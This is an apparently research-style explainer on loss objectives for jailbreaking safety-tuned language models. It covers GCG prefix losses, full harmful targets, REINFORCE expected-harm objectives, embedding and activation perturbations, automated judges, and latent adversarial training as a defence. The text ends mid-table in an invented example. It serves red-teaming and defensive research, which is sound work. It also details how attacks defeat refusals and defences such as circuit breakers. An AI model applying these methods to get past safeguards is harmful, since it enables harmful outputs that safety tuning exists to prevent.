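# Objectives for latent adversarial attacks on safety-tuned language models

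## Background: how a model refuses and where an attacker can intervene

A safety-tuned model is a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the text of a request, or to the numbers the model computes from that text, that leads the model to answer when it would otherwise have refused. Attackers who work with a model's internals usually find such a change with an optimisation procedure that lowers a loss, a single number meant to fall as the attack nears its goal. The choice of loss therefore determines what the procedure searches for. Defenders also use optimisation in latent adversarial training, where they perturb a model's internal activations and train it to behave well despite the perturbation. Most losses used for attack or defence are based on the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text.

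### The probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a four-word toy vocabulary. The word "all" has a logit of 1.2 and gets a probability of 0.44, "the" has a logit of 0.9 and gets 0.33, and the other two words share the rest. To write text, the program picks one token, appends it to the context and repeats the computation. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

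In the same example, once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The two-word completion "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule holds at any length. For a context x and a completion y made of tokens y₁ to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1).

A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to work with easily, so researchers take the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum that is lower when the completion is more probable. Each term of the sum is the cross-entropy at one position. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between a predicted distribution and the correct one. As Jurafsky and Martin show, when the correct distribution puts all its weight on one token, cross-entropy equals the negative log-probability of that token. For "all the" the terms are 0.82 and 0.26, which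 add up to 1.08.

Jurafsky and Martin average the terms over the length of the text, while a lecture on post-training from Georgia Tech adds them. The choice doesn't affect which attack scores best on one fixed completion, but it matters when comparing completions of different lengths, since a longer text nearly always has the larger sum.

A program can compute these terms without having the model generate any text. It feeds the model the given text and, at each position, reads off the probability of the actual next token, even if the model ranks another token higher. Jurafsky and Martin introduce this practice, called teacher forcing, as a part of training in which the model always receives the correct history instead of its own guesses. Attackers score a completion of their choosing in the same way.

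Teacher forcing takes little compute to score a completion, but the score doesn't determine whether the model would write that completion. Suppose each token in a ten-token completion has a probability of 0.625 given the tokens before it. The whole completion then has a probability of about 0.009, and greedy decoding would produce it in full, because each token is more probable than all its alternatives combined. If the first token instead has a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.99, the completion's probability is again about 0.009 and its cross-entropy is practically the same. However, greedy decoding would almost certainly start with a different token and might never reach the other nine.

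### What safety tuning trains a model to do

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Instruction tuning continues with the same cross-entropy loss on instructions paired with correct responses. The last stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of continuations for the same context, and trains the model to make the accepted kind more likely than before. Usually a human reader has marked one continuation in each pair as accepted and the other as rejected. In their example, the prompt is a request for help with embezzlement. The accepted continuation is a refusal that cites embezzlement being a felony, and the rejected one is the start of an explanation of how to do it.

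That example provides most of the notation needed to describe attacks. Let x be the harmful request, y_safe the refusal and y_harm a completion that complies. Safety tuning raises p(y_safe | x) and lowers p(y_harm | x). *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses the same short sentence of apology as y_safe for every request. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generates a separate pair of completions for each request. The refusals come from Llama2-7B-chat, a safety-tuned model instructed to refuse, and the harmful completions come from Zephyr-7B-Beta, a different model tuned to respond helpfully. The model under attack might therefore never have phrased an answer the way y_harm does.

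Softmax never returns exactly zero, so y_harm keeps some probability however thorough the tuning was. How much of the model's ability to write it survives is more contested. Sheshadri and colleagues draw on interpretability and fine-tuning research to argue that tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them. They cite Jain and colleagues, who likened fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. If they are right, an attacker doesn't need to teach the model anything, only to undo the suppression for the length of one answer. A model that had lost the relevant knowledge could still produce a compliant opening under attack, but the rest of the answer would be of little use to the person asking.

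### From the request to the output

A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, computes these probabilities from the request. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the architecture. The program first splits the request into tokens. It then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every entry in the vocabulary, and adds information about the token's position. The result is a list of vectors, one per token, all of the same length d, which was 512 in the original transformer.

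These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each block contains two components that matter here. Attention combines information from the current position and the positions before it, in a weighted sum. A feedforward network processes each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector it reads. Writing h for the vector at one position when it enters a block, and leaving out some detail, the block computes

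h′ = h + attention(norm(h), earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + feedforward(norm(h′)),

where "norm" rescales a vector to keep its values in a manageable range. The running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that the textbook takes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

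Two properties of this design help an attacker. Each block adds to the stream, so all later blocks read a stream that contains any vector the attacker inserts early. Attention also reaches back to earlier positions, so a change at the request's tokens affects the computation at every later position, and an attacker can alter the answer without intervening at the positions that produce it.

### Three places to intervene

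The most familiar attacks change the text. The attacker rewrites the request or adds tokens to it, for instance as a suffix, and the model processes the result as ordinary input. Someone who already has such a text needs only a public chat interface or a programming interface (API) to send it. Finding the text is harder, because the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length, and tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted slightly in a useful direction. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. GCG also needs gradients from inside a model, but attackers can compute these on small open models, and the resulting strings can work on large proprietary ones.

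An embedding attack changes the embedding vectors of the request's tokens but not the tokens themselves. In the notation of Xhonneux and colleagues, the attacker replaces E(vᵢ), the embedding of the i-th token, with E(vᵢ) + δᵢ. The perturbation δ is the collection of all the δᵢ, and the bound ε is the maximum size of each one. Because embeddings are continuous, the attacker can follow a gradient and adjust all of them at once by small amounts. The altered vectors generally don't match any token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type them.

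A hidden-activation attack makes the same kind of change at a later layer. Sheshadri and colleagues split the model into a function f, which maps the text to the activations at some layer, and a function g, which maps those activations to the output probabilities. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activations, so the model computes g(f(x) + δ). They perturb the residual stream only at the prompt positions, not the completion positions, because their training procedure optimizes the attacker and the model for different completions. They found that perturbing several layers, each with its own bound, usually gave better results than perturbing one. An embedding attack is the limiting case in which δ is added at the start of the residual stream. Both can reasonably be called latent attacks, though some authors use that name only for changes to hidden activations.

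Latent attacks require far more access than text attacks, because the attacker has to insert vectors into the model's computation and obtain gradients from it. This means running the model with access to its weights. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) note that commercial APIs usually accept only text, and that a perturbation found on one model does not carry over directly to another because every model has its own embedding space. A customer of a closed model therefore cannot mount a latent attack on it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, can. Schwinn and colleagues argue that this is enough for serious harm, because someone who wants to produce instructions for malicious software or run a network of troll accounts does not need a closed model.

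How much that matters depends on how capable the open models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag can be longer in specific fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anyone can therefore access the internals of a model that would have been close to the frontier half a year earlier. Sheshadri, Xhonneux and their colleagues experimented on much smaller models, with two to eight billion parameters,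 and it is unclear how well their results apply to the strongest open models of 2026.

Developers hold the weights of their own models, published or not, so they can use latent attacks to look for weaknesses. These attacks take little enough computation to repeat at every step of training. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2, an earlier training method based on GCG, used about 128 times as much computation on each adversarial example as their embedding attack did. The main question of their paper was whether a defence against vectors that no user can send also protects against text that users can send, which has to be tested by experiment.

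### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss L would respond to a small change in each coordinate of δ, takes a step in the direction that lowers it, and then, if δ has grown larger than the bound allows, shrinks it back. In one line,

δ ← Π_ε( δ − α ∇L(δ) ),

where ∇L(δ) is the gradient of the loss, α is the size of the step, and Π_ε is the projection. With ordinary Euclidean length, the projection leaves any vector no longer than ε as it is and scales a longer one down to length ε without turning it. If ε is 1 and a step ends at (1.2, 0.9), a vector of length 1.5, the projection returns (0.8, 0.6). The attacker repeats the two operations for a set number of rounds while the weights of the model stay fixed.

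Published versions of this step differ. Xhonneux and colleagues write it with a plus sign because they climb the log-probability of the target, whereas the formula above descends a loss. Both they and Schwinn and colleagues use only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, which makes the size of a step independent of the size of the gradient. Schwinn and colleagues' printed update adds the gradient of a loss that they say they want to minimise, so the plus sign should be a minus. They also drop the projection. In image recognition, where these methods come from, the bound keeps an altered picture looking like the original to a person. People don't look at embeddings, so an attacker who holds the weights has no particular reason to accept a limit.

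A bound makes more sense for someone who trains or tests a model. A large enough δ could overwrite the request entirely, and a successful attack would then show little about how the model handles that request. Values of ε from different papers are not directly comparable, because the papers define the bound differently. Xhonneux and colleagues limit the size of the change to each token's embedding, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, while Sheshadri and colleagues limit the size of the change at each attacked layer.

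The attacker chooses L. In a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards a chosen output, L can be the cross-entropy of a complete y_harm or of only a fixed compliant opening (the prefix loss). An untargeted attack instead raises the loss on the correct output, here y_safe, without specifying what the model should produce in its place.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge deems the model's answer harmful. The judge is nearly always automated, because a single paper may involve thousands of answers. It is a language model or a trained classifier that receives the answer, typically along with the request, and returns a verdict or a score. Sheshadri and colleagues use the StrongREJECT autograder, which runs on GPT-4o. Xhonneux and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a standard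 collection of harmful requests, and describe it as agreeing well with human judgement. Judges make errors, so a difference between two papers' results may come from their judges as much as from their attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues partly guard against this by also scoring their models with the HarmBench grader, and they find similar overall trends. Small samples also make the rate less reliable. Xhonneux and colleagues test on 40 requests because attacks such as GCG take a lot of compute, so a single changed verdict moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

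The loss and the success rate measure different things. An attacker can minimise the loss by gradient descent, but the success rate depends on a judge's assessment of the finished text. Schwinn and colleagues, whose loss rewarded an affirmative response, report a "trigger response rate" of 100 per cent for their unbounded embedding attack on Llama2-7B-chat. That figure appears to count whether the model began to comply, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the rest of the response. They observed that the model sometimes repeated the same phrase over and over after the attack.

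## What a fixed target completion rewards

A loss that rewards an affirmative opening can fall almost to zero while the model writes nothing harmful. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which uses such a loss, and most later attacks that optimise a prompt still use one.

### The prefix loss

For each request, Zou and colleagues fixed an opening for the model to produce, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Let y_pre be this opening and a the attacked input. The prefix loss is then

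L_prefix(a) = −log p(y_pre | a).

In GCG the attacked input is the request plus a suffix, and the attacker searches for the suffix tokens that make the loss smallest.

Zou and colleagues also considered using a specific harmful text, written out in full, as the target. They objected that a request usually has many suitable answers, some of them more probable for the model than the chosen text. A full text also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many. They considered a shorter target too, the first token alone, which earlier work on models that accept images had often found sufficient. In a text attack, however, the suffix could be an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. The model would then probably begin with "sure" and tell a joke. An opening that restates the request makes this shortcut much harder.

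The idea came from hand-written jailbreaks, in which people told the model to begin its reply with "sure". Zou and colleagues found that a few compliant tokens seemed to switch the model into a "mode" in which it went on to answer. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) still presents the probability of one exact compliant response as the general objective of token-level attacks. The rationale is still that a model conditions everything it writes on the text so far, so harmful content should follow an affirmative opening. The loss doesn't test this prediction, because it covers only the tokens of the opening.

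### Which continuations the loss counts

The probability of an opening is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this as

p(y_pre | a) = Σ_c p(y_pre ⊕ c | a),

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text and the sum runs over every possible continuation c. The equation follows from the product rule for completions. Each term equals p(y_pre | a) × p(c | a, y_pre), and the second factors add up to one. Some of these continuations are detailed harmful answers. In others the model stops after the opening, drifts into parody or changes its mind and refuses. All of them count towards the sum in proportion to their probability, whatever their content.

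An attack's chance of producing harm depends on three numbers. Let q be the probability of the opening, u the share of its continuations that are harmful, and v the probability of harmful answers that open in some other way. The probability of a harmful answer is then

J = qu + v.

The prefix loss is −log q, which does not depend on u or v. An attacker who descends it therefore moves in the direction of ∇q, whereas the gradient of J is u∇q + q∇u + ∇v.

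An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening (q) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Harmful share of its continuations (u) | 5% | 70% |
| Probability of other harmful answers (v) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Prefix loss (−log q) | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Probability of a harmful answer (J) | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The prefix loss is lower for A, although B is nine times as likely to yield harm. The other harmful answers account for much of B's lead, but without them B's probability of harm would still be 0.07, more than twice A's. Even if the attacker optimised A until q reached 1, with the continuations unchanged, the prefix loss would fall to zero, but the probability of harm would be 0.05, still below B's.

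Attack A is plausible. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B in which the target opening had a probability above 60 per cent. The model wrote the opening but then completed the answer harmlessly, which they describe as "almost mocking the attacker".

### The ideal objective

Zhu and colleagues compare the prefix loss with what an attacker really wants. They assume a judge that accepts an answer only if it complies with the request, is complete, and is faithful to it, meaning on-topic, detailed and realistic. If Y_x is the set of all answers to request x that the judge accepts, the ideal objective is

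L_ideal(a) = −log Σ_{y ∈ Y_x} p(y | a).

The sum is the same as J. In the invented example, the ideal loss is 3.51 for A and 1.31 for B, so it ranks them correctly.

The logarithm is outside the sum, so the ideal loss depends only on the total probability of the harmful answers in Y_x. If Y_x had only two members, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.001, the ideal loss would be 0.22, the negative logarithm of 0.801. Adding up the separate negative logarithms, as one does when training a model on a set of examples, would give 7.13. Most of that would penalise the attack for the second answer's low probability, even though an attacker has no reason to care which harmful answer appears.

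The sum has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and the judge would have to decide whether each one belongs to Y_x. Zhu and colleagues consider two ways around this. An attacker could sample many answers and count the harmful ones, but this is slow if it has to happen at every step. The attacker could also predict the rest of an answer from the model's current state, but existing techniques predict only a few tokens ahead, and recognising a good harmful answer often takes hundreds. A fixed target avoids both difficulties because one teacher-forced pass gives its exact probability.

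### Misspecified and overconstrained

Zhu and colleagues call the prefix loss misspecified because it can be near zero even when the answer is incomplete or unfaithful. To check this, they ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the answers by hand. At lower losses, the models refused directly less often but gave incomplete and unfaithful answers more often, and over 80 per cent of the attacks still failed.

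In their second check, they wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves, a technique known as prefilling, and let the model continue. This sets the prefix loss to zero by construction, so a weak optimiser could not explain any remaining failures. Direct refusals disappeared, but failures remained frequent. The check shows that a low prefix loss is not enough, although it is not quite equivalent to a perfect attack, because an adversarial suffix may also influence what the model writes after the opening.

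An attack with a misspecified target fails after the model has written the target, unlike the earlier case of a completion whose first token is so improbable that the model never starts it.

The prefix loss is also overconstrained, because it demands exact wording that may not suit the model. Llama-3 usually starts its answers with "Here" and seldom with "Sure", so part of the attacker's effort goes into forcing an unusual word. When Zhu and colleagues changed "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets for Llama-3, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also describe the standard openings as out of distribution for many modern models, and they expect defenders to protect against these openings first because they are so common. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this had already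 happened by 2024, because Gemma-2 rarely refused outright under attack and often began with the target opening before giving a useless answer. This behaviour is weaker evidence than the developers' training data would be.

Their own objective replaces the single opening with a small set S chosen for each model and request:

L_set(a) = −log Σ_{y ∈ S} p(y | a).

No member of S may be the beginning of another, since the sum would then count the same answers twice. To choose the members, Zhu and colleagues estimate q from how probable each candidate is before the attack, and u from how often the model continues it harmfully when they prefill it. Adding log q and log u with equal weight would rank openings by the harm each produces before any optimisation. They give log u much more weight, which is sensible because the attack will raise q later. The two criteria often conflict, since longer openings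 tend to have a higher u and a lower q. Using a set makes both faults less severe, but the loss still does not include u once the optimisation has started.

### A complete answer as the target

The attacker can instead lengthen the target until it is a complete harmful answer, y_harm. If the judge accepts this answer, it belongs to Y_x, and its probability cannot exceed the probability of the whole set. Therefore

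−log p(y_harm | a) ≥ −log J(a).

The loss on a complete harmful answer is an upper bound on the ideal loss, so an attacker who drives it close to zero is almost certain to produce harm. A prefix loss close to zero doesn't guarantee harm, because the result also depends on u, the share of answers with that opening that are harmful.

However, the bound can be very loose. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a loss of 21. The same model might comply almost every time in slightly different words, which would put the ideal loss near zero. A complete target is therefore more overconstrained than an opening, as Zou and colleagues' objection about the many suitable answers implied. A low loss on a complete target shows that the attack is strong, but a high loss is inconclusive. The prefix loss is inconclusive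 whether it is low or high.

Anyone who uses this loss must already have the harmful answer, so it is of little use for obtaining information. It suits a developer who wants to test whether an attack can make a model produce a given kind of text, or to train the model against the attack. Sheshadri and colleagues used another model to generate complete harmful answers for such training.

### Expected harm over sampled answers

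Geisler and colleagues drop the fixed text as the aim of the attack. They have a judge score each answer y with a reward R(y) between 0 and 1, and maximise the expected reward over the answers that the model would give:

J(a) = E[ R(y) ], with y drawn from p(y | a).

If R is 1 for the answers in Y_x and 0 for all others, J equals the sum inside the ideal objective. If R is a well-calibrated probability that an answer is harmful, J is the probability of harm. Either way, an attacker who maximises J pursues the ideal objective, and can estimate J from samples because it is an expectation.

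A gradient-based attack also needs to know how J changes with the input. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇J(a) = Σ_y R(y) ∇p(y | a) = Σ_y p(y | a) R(y) ∇log p(y | a) = E[ R(y) ∇log p(y | a) ].

This is the policy gradient of REINFORCE (Williams, 1992). It is normally used to adjust a model's weights, but in an attack the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The derivation assumes that the reward for a given answer does not depend on the attack, and Geisler and colleagues ensure this by showing the judge the original request. To estimate the gradient, the attacker samples some answers, scores them and averages the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighted by the scores. This does not require differentiating through the judge.

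With few samples the average is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from each reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because E[ b ∇log p(y | a) ] = b ∇Σ_y p(y | a), and the probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The only requirement is that b must not depend on the answer that it adjusts. The leave-one-out baseline meets it by using the average reward of the other samples. For K answers y₁ to y_K, and apart from a constant factor,

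∇J(a) ≈ Σᵢ [ R(yᵢ) − (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(yⱼ) ] ∇log p(yᵢ | a).

Suppose the attacker draws four answers, and the judge gives the one harmful answer a reward of 1 and the other three 0. The harmful answer gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. The update has a toward term, which raises the probability of the harmful answer, and away terms, which lower the probability of the three harmless ones. If all four answers are harmless, or all four are fully harmful, every weight is zero and the update changes nothing. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by including an imaginary extra answer with a reward of 0.1 when averaging rewards to form each baseline. With four harmless answers, the baseline is then 0.025, so every weight is slightly negative and the update pushes away from them. With four fully harmful answers, it is 0.775, so every weight is positive and the update pushes towards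 them.

The prefix loss is the special case in which the sampler always returns y_pre, the reward is always 1, and there is no baseline. The formula then reduces to ∇log p(y_pre | a), the direction in which the prefix loss falls. Geisler and colleagues describe the fixed target as a biased estimator of the expected reward. It does not account for the answers the model would actually give, and it assigns the full reward to an opening regardless of what follows.

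Their working attack retains some of this bias. A safety-tuned model refuses nearly every time at first. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, four draws would include a harmful answer about once in 2,500 attempts. The attack therefore uses a random answer, the greedy answer, a seed answer (usually the familiar affirmative opening), and the most likely harmful answer seen so far. Geisler and colleagues do not correct the estimate for this selection, although they think they largely could. Sampling also adds computation. In one comparison, a GCG step with the new objective took on average 9.4 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

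### Consistent objectives

Geisler and colleagues reject the prefix loss by a standard that comes from work on image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, although nearly all had passed tests with attacks designed for them. They advise attackers to use a consistent loss, meaning one for which a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. They distinguish consistency from ease of optimisation. A better search method could help when a loss is hard to optimise, but an inconsistent loss can fail even with "an all-powerful optimizer", because its best value may not correspond to a successful attack.

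AdvPrefix identifies two faults in fixed targets, and they roughly match this distinction. An overconstrained target is mainly hard to reach, while a misspecified one is inconsistent. The hypothetical attacks A and B are enough to prove that the prefix loss is inconsistent, because the attack with the better loss is weaker.

This matters most when someone tests a defence. If an attack fails under a consistent loss, either the model is robust or the optimiser missed a successful attack. An inconsistent loss adds a third possibility, that the attacker searched for the wrong thing. Geisler and colleagues found that circuit breakers, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text, stopped nearly all prefix-loss attacks but far fewer of their own attacks.

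Expected reward is consistent only asymptotically, with enough unbiased samples. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the loss in their experiments is "not strictly consistent", because it uses selected samples, only one random draw and a baseline that changes from step to step. They say this loss correlates well with progress, but they use a modified score to pick the best prompt from a run.

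Consistency also depends on how attack strength is measured. Geisler and colleagues optimise the expected reward but, following common practice, evaluate only the greedy answer. Attack B might score zero on that test if its most probable answer were a refusal. Beyer and colleagues argue that the greedy answer is a poor guide to risk when many users sample from a model. In n independent draws, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − J)ⁿ. For n = 50, this is 78 per cent for A and almost 100 per cent for B. For a given request, a higher J always means a higher chance of at least one harmful answer, so the ideal objective remains consistent by this measure.

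Beyer and colleagues also tried a loss with no target completion. It rewards entropy, or spread, in the distribution of the first token, so that repeated sampling explores many different openings. Although nothing in this loss refers to harm, with 50 samples per request it performed about as well as the prefix loss on three of four models.

### The judge as part of the loss

When a judge supplies the reward, the judge's errors become part of the objective. Geisler and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a response is harmful and convert the relative probability of "yes" into a reward between 0 and 1. This reward is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it does little to help the attacker gradually improve a poor answer. To compensate, they also score the opening of each answer, cut off at several lengths.

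A lenient judge can reintroduce misspecification. Zhu and colleagues compared three common judges with their own hand labels and found that all three overestimated success, mostly by accepting incomplete or unfaithful answers. On Gemma-2, the inflated success rate was nearly 40 per cent, while the true rate was about 10 per cent. One of the three was the HarmBench judge, which Geisler and colleagues use as their reward in GCG. An attack can raise its reward under such a judge with the same useless answers that achieve a low prefix loss.

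Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random selection of their outputs. Their GCG results cannot show how much of the measured success depends on the judge, because the same judge provides both the reward and the final verdict. Their version of projected gradient descent is more informative because it uses separate judges. On Gemma 1.1 2B with the new objective, the judge that provided the reward counted 96 per cent of attacks as successful, while the other judge counted 70 per cent on answers of the same length. With the prefix loss, the figures were 66 and 58 per cent. On longer answers, the second judge's figure for the new objective rose to 82 per cent. Part of the new objective's apparent success therefore depended on the judge, but a large part did not.

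Using StrongREJECT as the judge, Beyer and colleagues found that GCG mostly made refusals rarer and hardly changed how harmful the remaining answers were. They had expected the prefix loss to be the cause, because it cannot distinguish between answers that already comply. But the attack with the REINFORCE objective produced very similar curves, and they leave the reason open. One possible reason is a lenient reward judge, which would stop rewarding better answers once the model no longer refused. The prefix loss therefore may not explain every useless answer.

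### From prompts to perturbations

The losses above depend on the attacked input only through the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The same formulas therefore apply if an attacker replaces the rewritten prompt a with the original request plus a perturbation δ, added to the embeddings or hidden activations. The probability of the opening still includes the probability of harmless continuations, the loss on a complete harmful answer still bounds the ideal loss, and the policy gradient still holds, with the derivative taken with respect to δ.

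The loss is generally easier to lower in a latent attack than in a token attack. In GCG, Zou and colleagues use the gradient only to shortlist promising token replacements, then compute the exact loss for a selection of candidates. A latent attacker steps directly along the gradient and can adjust far more numbers. An attack on twenty tokens makes twenty choices from the vocabulary, while an attack on twenty embeddings of length 512 can adjust 10,240 coordinates. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the harm from an overconstrained target to the limits on tokens, so such a target should do less harm in a latent attack with a generous bound ε, though a tight bound could bring the problem back.

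Misspecification has no such remedy, because a latent attacker who reaches a prefix loss of zero is in much the same position as someone who prefills the opening, and still depends on what the model writes next. The main difference is that δ remains at the request's positions while the model generates the rest of the answer, so it can raise or lower the harmful share u as well as change q. The repeated phrases that Schwinn and colleagues saw after their unbounded embedding attack would be an example of δ lowering u.

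A complete harmful answer also becomes a more realistic target when the attacker can adjust thousands of coordinates. But a large δ might then supply the content of the answer, so a low loss would no longer show that the model already had the knowledge. Testing the same δ on requests not used in the optimisation would help to distinguish what the model knew from what δ supplied.

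## How latent adversarial training changes the objective

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the developer searches for a latent perturbation δ that makes the model misbehave, then updates the model's weights so that it behaves well with δ still in place. The developer controls both the attack and the training, and usually already has an example of the harmful answer, so a complete y_harm is a natural target for the attack.

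Latent adversarial training (LAT) began in image recognition. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit the method to a 2018 paper by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, used the name for a way of training classifiers whose intermediate layers were still vulnerable after ordinary adversarial training. Casper and colleagues later applied LAT to language models with up to seven billion parameters.

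### Two nested problems

Let θ be the model's weights, and let p(y | x, δ) be the probability of completion y when the program adds δ to the activations for request x. In each round, the inner attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for

δ* = argmin L_attack(δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where "argmin" means the δ that makes the loss smallest. The developer then keeps δ* fixed and moves the weights,

θ ← θ − η ∇L_model(θ, δ*),

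where η is the size of the step and ∇ is now the gradient with respect to θ. The attacker uses projected gradient descent, so in practice δ* is a good perturbation and not necessarily the best one. The next round uses new requests and needs a new search.

The search for δ* takes many passes through the model, so developers often update the weights several times per search. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses four updates. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which trains models not to leak private information, uses two. Each update changes the model that δ* was chosen to attack, so δ* may no longer be a strong attack by the last update.

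A fresh δ* doesn't guarantee progress either. The developer wants to lower the worst-case loss, meaning the loss under whichever δ within the bound is worst for the current weights. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample to the usual argument that stepping against the gradient at an optimal δ lowers this loss. In the counterexample, the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. This can happen when several perturbations tie for worst, because a weight change that helps against one of them may make another more effective. The attacker may find that other perturbation in a later round, but nothing in a single round guarantees that it will.

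### Pushing away from the refusal

Casper and colleagues use one loss for both sides. The attacker raises the model's loss on the correct output, which for a harmful request is y_safe, and the developer lowers it:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ −log p(y_safe | x, δ) ],

where the sum runs over the training examples and each example has its own δ. This is a zero-sum game, because anything the attacker gains the defender loses. The attack is also untargeted, and Casper and colleagues leave targeted attacks to later work.

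Casper and colleagues want to remove failures that nobody has found yet, such as new kinds of jailbreak, and trojans, which are behaviours that someone has planted through the training data and that appear only with a hidden trigger. An untargeted loss suits this aim because a developer who has never seen a failure has no y_harm for it. Their perturbations stand in for unknown inputs, and they state that they are not defending against someone with access to the activations. They expect many failures to be easier to trigger by perturbing the model's internal representations, which are more abstract and compact than raw text.

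δ can produce activations that no input could. The inner attacker therefore searches a larger space than the set of prompts, which helps it find failures that a search over prompts would miss. However, part of the model's training may be on states that no user could bring about. Casper and colleagues limit this by clipping the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch.

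### Pushing towards a harmful answer

A developer who wants to prevent jailbreaks does know roughly what the failure looks like. Sheshadri and colleagues use this knowledge by giving the attacker a target. In the simplest version, the attacker minimises −log p(y_harm | x, δ). Their version for refusal training has two terms:

L_attack = −log p(y_harm | x, δ) − log(1 − p(y_safe | x, δ)).

The first is the toward term, which falls as the harmful completion becomes more probable. The other is the away term, which falls to zero as the probability of the refusal does. The defender's loss has the same form with the labels swapped:

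L_defence = −log p(y_safe | x, δ) − log(1 − p(y_harm | x, δ)).

A model could score well on this loss by refusing everything. The developer therefore adds a loss on benign requests x_b with helpful responses y_b, which the program computes without any perturbation:

L_benign = −log p(y_b | x_b)

L_model = L_defence + L_benign.

In their experiments on Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced this benign loss with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's predictions on benign requests with those of a frozen copy of the original model. This trains the model to preserve its original behavior on those requests, instead of imitating the benign dataset as it would with cross-entropy. The researchers suggest that the KL version is better when the dataset is of lower quality than the model's own answers.

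One reason to leave δ out of the benign loss is that ordinary users don't perturb activations. Another, practical reason is that the attacker fits δ to the token positions of one harmful request, and a benign request has different tokens and usually a different length.

### An invented case

Suppose the attacker is choosing between two perturbations for the same request. The model mostly complies under δ₁ and mostly produces nonsense under δ₂. The probabilities below are invented, and much higher than a long completion would have.

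| | δ₁ | δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| p(y_harm) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| p(y_safe) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Probability of nonsense | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Untargeted attack: −log p(y_safe), maximised | 1.90 | 4.61 |
| Targeted attack: L_attack, minimised | 0.67 | 3.01 |
| L_defence | 2.81 | 4.66 |

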